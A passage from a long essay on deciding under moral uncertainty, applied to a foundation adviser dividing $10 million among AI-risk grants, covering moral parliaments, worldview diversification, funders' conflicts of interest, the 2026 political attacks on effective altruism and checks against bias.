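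In their main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts clams too, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork. She would most enjoy a pork pie, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She orders the pie if she follows the view she finds most likely, and the linguine if she picks the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because few delegates want it most but none strongly objects.

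In the adviser's parliament, 40 delegates represent people alive now, 30 represent longtermism and 30 represent the relational view. Without deals, B wins with 40 votes. But the first two groups both do better if they vote together for A. In the next table, each group's share of the money equals its share of the votes, so that every figure is in that view's own units.

| Division of the $10 million | People alive now | Longtermism | Relational score |
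|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: B $4m, C $3m, D $3m | 22,300 QALYs | 6.75 million lives | 0.45 |
| First two groups back A: A $7m, D $3m | 23,900 QALYs | 7 million lives | 0.30 |
| Relational delegates move $2m to C: B $4m, C $5m, D $1m | 24,500 QALYs | 11.25 million lives | 0.35 |

With 70 votes, A would win the whole budget, even though it is nobody's first choice. The relational delegates could prevent this by offering to move $2 million from D to C if the longtermists abandon the deal. All three groups would prefer that to A getting the whole budget. But once the longtermists went back to C, the relational delegates would do better to return their $2 million to D, and the first two groups would again have a reason to agree on A.

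The result therefore depends on who makes the first offer, whether promises are binding, and which voting rule the delegates use. If they voted on two options at a time by simple majority, C would beat A and B by 60 votes to 40 each, and D by 70 to 30.

A parliament does avoid some of the other problems. The adviser can divide a theory into several versions without changing its number of delegates, and nobody gets more delegates by claiming that the stakes are enormous. But majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who settles one decision at a time may then make a series of choices that every delegate regrets. Newberry and Ord say this problem would disappear if the parliament settled all of a person's decisions at once, but that would be too complicated to be much practical help.

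Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built an online tool that lets users fill a parliament and try several methods on 19 hypothetical projects. Its researchers created a parliament based roughly on the moral views that effective altruists reported in a 2019 survey, in which about two thirds identified as utilitarians. They then gave it nine projects on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

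| Method | What the parliament funded |
|---|---|
| Follow the most likely view | Work on catastrophic risks |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several areas, with little for standard global health projects |
| Give each view a share of the budget, with or without bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

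Every row used the same moral views and factual assumptions. Changing the factual assumptions also made a large difference. When the researchers multiplied the assumed scale of one project against existential risk by ten, it became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and bargaining, but not under approval voting. So an adviser who reports only her credences leaves out much of what determines the grant.

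### Splitting the budget among worldviews

The adviser could also divide the money among the views in proportion to their weights and spend each share on the option that view ranks first. B would get $4 million, C $3 million and D $3 million. A would get nothing, although it comes second on two of the three views and has a higher weighted total than B or D.

Coefficient Giving is the best-known funder to split its money this way. Karnofsky gave its early reasons in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He uses "worldview" to mean a combination of moral beliefs and debatable beliefs about facts and methods.

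He began with the case against splitting. On his estimates, buying bednets saved a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages gave hens the equivalent of an extra year of life for about one cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but they do no good if hens don't matter. It would be a coincidence if the two were about equally good, so a funder who splits its money between them is probably wasting much of it.

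Karnofsky's main reply was that returns diminish. He guessed that in some fields, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and a tenth of its budget would do 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly does 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best worldview does only 10 at that rate. He added that this argument holds only if the worldviews have fairly similar expected value. If one is thousands of times better, diminishing returns can't make up the difference.

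He also imagined that people with different values might agree, before any of them knew who would become rich, that whoever did would put some money into the others' causes. On the same guess about returns, the rich person would lose about half of what they could achieve for their own cause, while the others would gain a great deal.

Coefficient Giving now puts less weight on expected value. In *Worldview Diversification*, it calls moral pluralism its most compelling reason for splitting its budget between worldviews. It argues that worldviews often have no shared scale, because people disagree about what kinds of things matter as well as how much they matter, though it admits this position is controversial. It therefore divides money according to how credible each worldview seems, without a precise formula, and accepts that "we will fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

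Its four worldviews are global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. It mentions that a single scale can't capture an outlook based on "present-day reciprocity and shared social bonds", but none of the four is built around one. Even if a funder splits its money fairly among the worldviews on its list, any worldview it left out may get nothing.

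### When splitting wastes money

Coefficient Giving says smaller donors, and donors with more conviction, may do better to concentrate their giving. The adviser's $10 million is small enough for this advice to be relevant. If others already spend $200 million on each option and returns are logarithmic, the foundation's second $5 million to the same option does only about 2% less good than its first, so diminishing returns give it almost no reason to split the money.

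If the adviser accepts the common scale from 0 to 1, splitting the money among B, C and D is worse than giving it all to C, because the split has a weighted total of 0.42 and C alone has 0.58. She can defend the split only by arguing that the scale is unreliable or that each view has a claim to a share of the money.

Small grants can also fail completely. If D depends on a court case that would cost $5 million, a $3 million grant may achieve nothing unless another funder adds the rest. The adviser should work out the smallest useful grant for each option before dividing the budget.

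Splitting a budget is most wasteful when the views call for opposite actions. If one share paid for a campaign to slow AI development and another for a campaign to speed it up, the two might cancel out. Both sides would do better if they agreed to spend the money instead on something they both value, such as independent audits.

Other foundations also fund AI risk work. If they spend heavily on B but hardly anything on D, the adviser could give all her money to D and still make AI risk funding as a whole more evenly divided.

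### Relational duties as limits on the choice

So far, the relational view has had a score and a share of the budget like any other view, which may misrepresent it. Someone who owes a debt doesn't normally compare repaying it with other good uses of the money. Rethink Priorities acknowledges a related problem with its tool, since a system that scores value may not suit people who think in terms of what is permissible.

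The alternative is to meet the duty first and then choose how to spend the rest. Suppose the foundation's money came from a company whose scoring program harmed the people in D, and that $2 million would repair the harm. The adviser sets aside the $2 million and rescales her credences in the other two views to 57% and 43%, keeping their ratio the same. On the same scale as before, A now totals 0.63 and C 0.61, so she gives $2 million to D and $8 million to A. When she scored the relational view along with the others, C had the highest total and D got nothing.

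This method is only as reliable as the adviser's account of the duty. If the foundation owes nobody anything, the relational view sets no limit and has no effect on how the budget is divided, even though it might still favour C because of how domination affects people's relationships.

It is also unclear how a limit should work for someone who only partly believes in it. If the adviser treats the duty as absolute, even a 1% credence would bind her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats a tiny chance of breaking a very weighty constraint as the same kind of problem as a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome. If she ignores the duty unless she is sure of it, she may fail to fulfil a duty she really has.

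She can at least work out what would be lost on the other views. Moving $2 million from A to D loses 6,400 expected QALYs for people alive now and gains 1,000. On the longtermist view, it also loses 2 million expected future lives. At 30% credence in the relational view, some people would pay the debt and others would not. Neither group could settle the matter with a formula without first putting a figure on how bad it is to leave a debt unpaid. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2019) warns that philosophers have drawn practical conclusions from moral uncertainty too simplistically, and a foundation could easily make the same mistake by adding up scores it has no good way to check.

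## Who makes the choice, and what can bias it

How the adviser divided the $10 million depended heavily on her credences. The foundation's trustees can replace her if they dislike the result. Options A (research against loss of control), B (safeguards against AI-assisted biological attacks) and C (work against the use of AI to seize power) address dangers that 8 billion people face, but those people can't replace her, and most of them will never hear of the grant.

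She may also have a bias that nobody notices. When only people alive now count, B's lead over A is small, and overstating A's effect by slightly more than a quarter would put A first. The figures are so uncertain that an error of that size would be almost impossible to detect.

### Companies that warn about their own products

Medical research gives some idea of how much funding can influence conclusions. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that drug and device studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. Estimates of AI risk leave much more room for judgement, and so for bias, than those studies, which measured things that had already happened.

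An AI company can gain from warning about extreme risk. The warning makes its products sound powerful and may lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), adds that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about. The company keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the company can present itself as responsible without answering for harms it is already causing.

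This argument has become weaker since 2025. Concern about loss of control can now reduce a company's income, since it has led both OpenAI and Anthropic to delay training runs. Anthropic's warnings have also made it a political target as it prepares for a share sale that investors expect to set a record, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

Other people gain if the public thinks the danger is small. The heads of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Microsoft are trying to spread a more positive message about AI. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". The US government also has a stake, because a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares have pushed up. So an adviser who learns that someone has a financial interest still has to work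 out which way it would bias them.

### Funders, friends and critics

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Its page about the grant disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Karnofsky, now Daniela's husband, also works.

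Anthropic's early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist and later imprisoned for fraud, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune has paid for much of Coefficient Giving's work. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes Moskovitz as a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

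In 2023, Anthropic announced the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses part of the company's board. They included Zachary Robinson, who now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. Anthropic said the trustees had no financial stake in the company.

These ties don't show that any particular grant was a mistake, but they suggest where to look for one. A funder with shares in an AI company has a reason to favour safety research the company can use over lawsuits against it or a campaign to halt its work. Giving the shares to a charity would only partly solve the problem, because the charity would have more to spend if the company did well. Friendship can also bias a funder, since people tend to trust their friends' judgement.

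Some of the same people have influence in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes the Horizon Institute, whose advisory board once included Matheny. Placing a fellow in an office shows access but doesn't prove that the fellow changed a policy. Matheny gave better evidence of influence at an internal meeting in October 2023, when he said RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action.

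Critics of this work have interests too. Loi and colleagues conclude that attention should go to accountability for existing systems, the area AlgorithmWatch works on. They say longtermists and effective altruists receive "outsized resources" and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety. They give no comparable figure for accountability work.

A shortage of funders can also keep critics quiet. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote in 2021 that some colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing a critique of research on existential risk, largely for fear of offending donors. If their account of this private dispute is accurate, an adviser who finds little public criticism of a field shouldn't take that as a sign that its researchers agree.

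### The democratic objection

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential approach to existential risk rests on an unrepresentative set of moral beliefs, including longtermism and the hope that technology will bring about a far better future. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity could die out from the question of why that would be bad. People with many different values could then use the research, and the public would have a say in what to do about the risks.

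Loi and colleagues argue that putting extinction prevention first is a controversial decision, even though it looks politically neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. They call this an "illusion of neutrality". The mathematics can hide the controversy, because it is easier to enter a trillion future lives in a calculation than a violation of someone's dignity. They also suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against an existential threat, but they admit that it would take empirical research to show whether longtermists neglect such risks.

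For example, the adviser assumed that D (audits and legal aid) does nothing for the far future, which was a bigger assumption than it appeared. With 100 trillion people still to come, legal aid would save 100,000 expected lives if, by keeping courts and governments trustworthy, it reduced the chance of extinction by even one in a billion. A would still save 100 times as many, so correcting the assumption wouldn't change the longtermist ranking.

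The choice of unit can favour one group. In The New Republic's example of cancer research, counting lives saved equally directs more money to cancers that affect older adults, while counting years of life directs more to children's cancers. An adviser who uses QALYs makes a similar choice for everyone in the table.

Even under this objection, a foundation could pay for legal aid without a vote. The objection has more force when a grant would impose something on people who disagree. Option E would do this if its campaign for slower AI development succeeded and delayed new medicines. Even then, a national vote would leave out foreigners and future generations, who may have the most at stake.

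### Who the effective altruists are

Survey data give some support to the charge that a narrow group is speaking for humanity. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 68.8% were men, 75% were white, 70% leaned left politically and the average age was 32.4. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP, in an article published by The Standard, that the movement's reliance on numbers may appeal more to engineers and entrepreneurs than to humanities graduates.

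The survey is a poor guide to AI safety researchers, though, because many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare, and someone can work on AI safety without belonging to the movement. Its members also disagree about priorities. The philosopher Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. In that survey, 61% would have put the movement's resources into relieving the present suffering of people and animals, and 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

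The typical member may have less influence than the few donors and organisations that control most of the money. Members who would prefer to fund bednets have no vote on how Moskovitz spends his fortune.

### Where the ideas came from

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make a broader criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of a technological utopia, and that they inherited parts of that vision from twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, promoted transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

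Gebru and Torres think the same ideals now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, the race harms marginalised people and concentrates power, while the companies building these systems claim to benefit everyone. They would prefer AI systems with narrow, well-defined purposes, because engineers can test whether such systems are safe.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend transhumanism from the left, objected in 2023 to bundling these movements together. They argued that doing so treats very different people as a single conspiracy and ignores the left-wing history of many of these ideas. The movements overlap more clearly in membership than in origin. According to The Standard, effective altruism grew out of Singer's 1972 argument about famine and the work of charity evaluators, while rationalism grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing about AI. The bundle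 includes both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to ban it.

People on the right describe the same movement in different ways. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* attributes the movement's success partly to a post-war belief that loyalty to nation, religion and family leads to fascism. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compares concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote in a post quoted by ABC Color that in both cases a few enlightened people claim special knowledge of the future and conclude that they must restrain everyone else for their own good.

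Even if one of these histories is right, the adviser can't learn from it whether AI systems could escape human control. Karl Pearson, who developed the modern measure of statistical correlation, was a committed eugenicist. Scientists who reject his politics still use his formula because they can check it themselves.

The origin of a belief matters more when nobody can check whether the belief is true. If an adviser accepts a 5% chance of extinction only because people she respects accept it, and then learns that they all got the figure from one another, she has lost most of her reason to believe it. History can also suggest what to check. For example, saving a disabled person's life may count for less in QALYs than saving someone else's. Anyone who knows the history of eugenics has good reason to ask whether that is acceptable. The invented table avoids the problem only by assuming that everyone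 saved would be in full health.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the argument over who should set priorities became part of American party politics. After Amodei called for slower AI development, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. Scribner reports that Trump told the head of Nvidia the idea of AI taking over was a hoax.

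A memo by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House then circulated inside it. The adviser wrote that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and future people and possible machine minds over living Americans. The adviser also named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, though Amodei says he is not a member.

These criticisms combine several kinds of claim. One is the factual claim that the danger is a hoax. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against that claim, although it doesn't show that extinction is likely. The memo also mentions Bankman-Fried's fraud, which has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

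The complaint about foreigners is a moral one, and Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a reprint of the Compact essay, puts it more carefully. People naturally love their own children more than strangers, and the essay holds that their obligations follow the same pattern. This is a serious objection to sending bednets abroad instead of helping neighbours, but a weak one to option A, because Americans would die in an extinction too, and A passed the government's cost-benefit test even when the test counted only American deaths.

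Concern about AI extends beyond effective altruists and the left. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the campaign group Humans First asking Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Sacks has called Humans First a front for effective altruists. A conservative who belongs to both Humans First and the effective altruism movement denies this in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

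Trump's officials disagreed as well. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Sacks persuaded Trump in May to drop a planned order on government review of AI models. It says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was unhappy with this, as he feared that AI-led cyberattacks could damage the banking system.

From the left, The New Republic argues that effective altruism gives very rich people an excuse to gather wealth and power, encourages deference to a chosen elite and can lead to disregard for people's well-being. It accepts that this isn't true of everyone in the movement and that some effective altruists fund worthwhile projects.

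Singer writes that the administration has misunderstood effective altruism, a movement that aims to save lives, reduce suffering and prevent catastrophes. He says he has often criticised other effective altruists for focusing too much on extinction from AI, but he now thinks that controlling AI is no longer a long-term issue. Robinson, another effective altruist, told AFP that some of the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them and that it should explain them better (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). In the same article, he says it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health has received much more money for years.

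On the forum, the conservative who defended Humans First called the attacks the movement's worst public relations crisis and wanted a much stronger response. Some commenters thought replying would only draw more attention. Others pointed out that, judging by Wikipedia traffic, the public was far less interested than after Bankman-Fried's company collapsed. One commenter suspected that some effective altruists welcomed a fight with Trump because it might attract young left-wing supporters. The conservative replied that this would throw away 15 years of trying to stay non-partisan.

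The adviser risks judging options by who supports them. If she expects the government to punish grantees who work on A, she has reason to lower her estimate of what the grant can achieve, but not her estimate of how likely loss of control is.

### Five checks on a ranking

The adviser can make some errors easier to find, even though she can't remove every bias. She can start by listing her financial interests, past employers and close friends in the field, and asking the experts who advise her to do the same. These lists would show whether everyone who vouched for an option stands to gain from it.

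Disclosure can backfire, however. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't correct for it enough. So an adviser who discloses an interest should also get an estimate from someone with no stake in the answer, and if she has a large interest in an option, she should leave the final decision on it to others.

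Before looking at new evidence, she should write down what would change her ranking. For example, she might decide to move A below D if she came to think the chance of AI killing everyone was below 0.8%, where the two are equal in the invented figures. She could then see whether she keeps finding new reasons for the same conclusion.

The best evidence for this check comes from other fields. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare in advance what they would measure. Other practices changed over the same period, so this requirement may not explain the whole difference. In an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), telling people to be fair did little to stop them favouring studies that supported their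 views on the death penalty. It worked much better to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

Varying the doubtful inputs shows whether a ranking depends on one guess. The adviser could try several values for each probability and ask a colleague to fill in the table without seeing hers. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't, because they made different but defensible choices about how to analyse the data. A single team's result would not have shown this disagreement. But varying the inputs can't reveal a harm that everyone left out of the table.

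People affected by an option are more likely to notice such a harm, or to point out that the proposed remedy isn't what they need. In 2019, the research organisation IDinsight reported a survey, partly funded by GiveWell, of about 1,800 people in poor communities in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents valued saving lives over raising incomes more strongly than GiveWell had assumed, and GiveWell changed the weights in its calculations. The adviser could ask people who have been refused loans about D, exiles from authoritarian countries about C, and a random sample of the public about A and B. She can't ask future generations, so this check will tend to favour people who can answer.

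Finally, she should set a date for reviewing the ranking, so that she notices when the facts have changed. Loi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that longtermism and effective altruism suited the US administration's political activity, and a year later the administration was attacking effective altruists by name. Atanasov and colleagues (2020) found that forecasters who revised their estimates often and in small steps were more accurate, although this may be a habit of good forecasters rather than the cause of their accuracy. If uncontrollable systems are as close as Rodriguez fears, an annual review would be too infrequent, and the foundation might hold back part of the money and decide again every three months.

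Someone other than the adviser should lead that review. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, some business students chose which division of a company should receive research money, and then learned how it had performed. When the division had done badly, they gave it more money in the next round than students who had taken over after someone else made the same choice.
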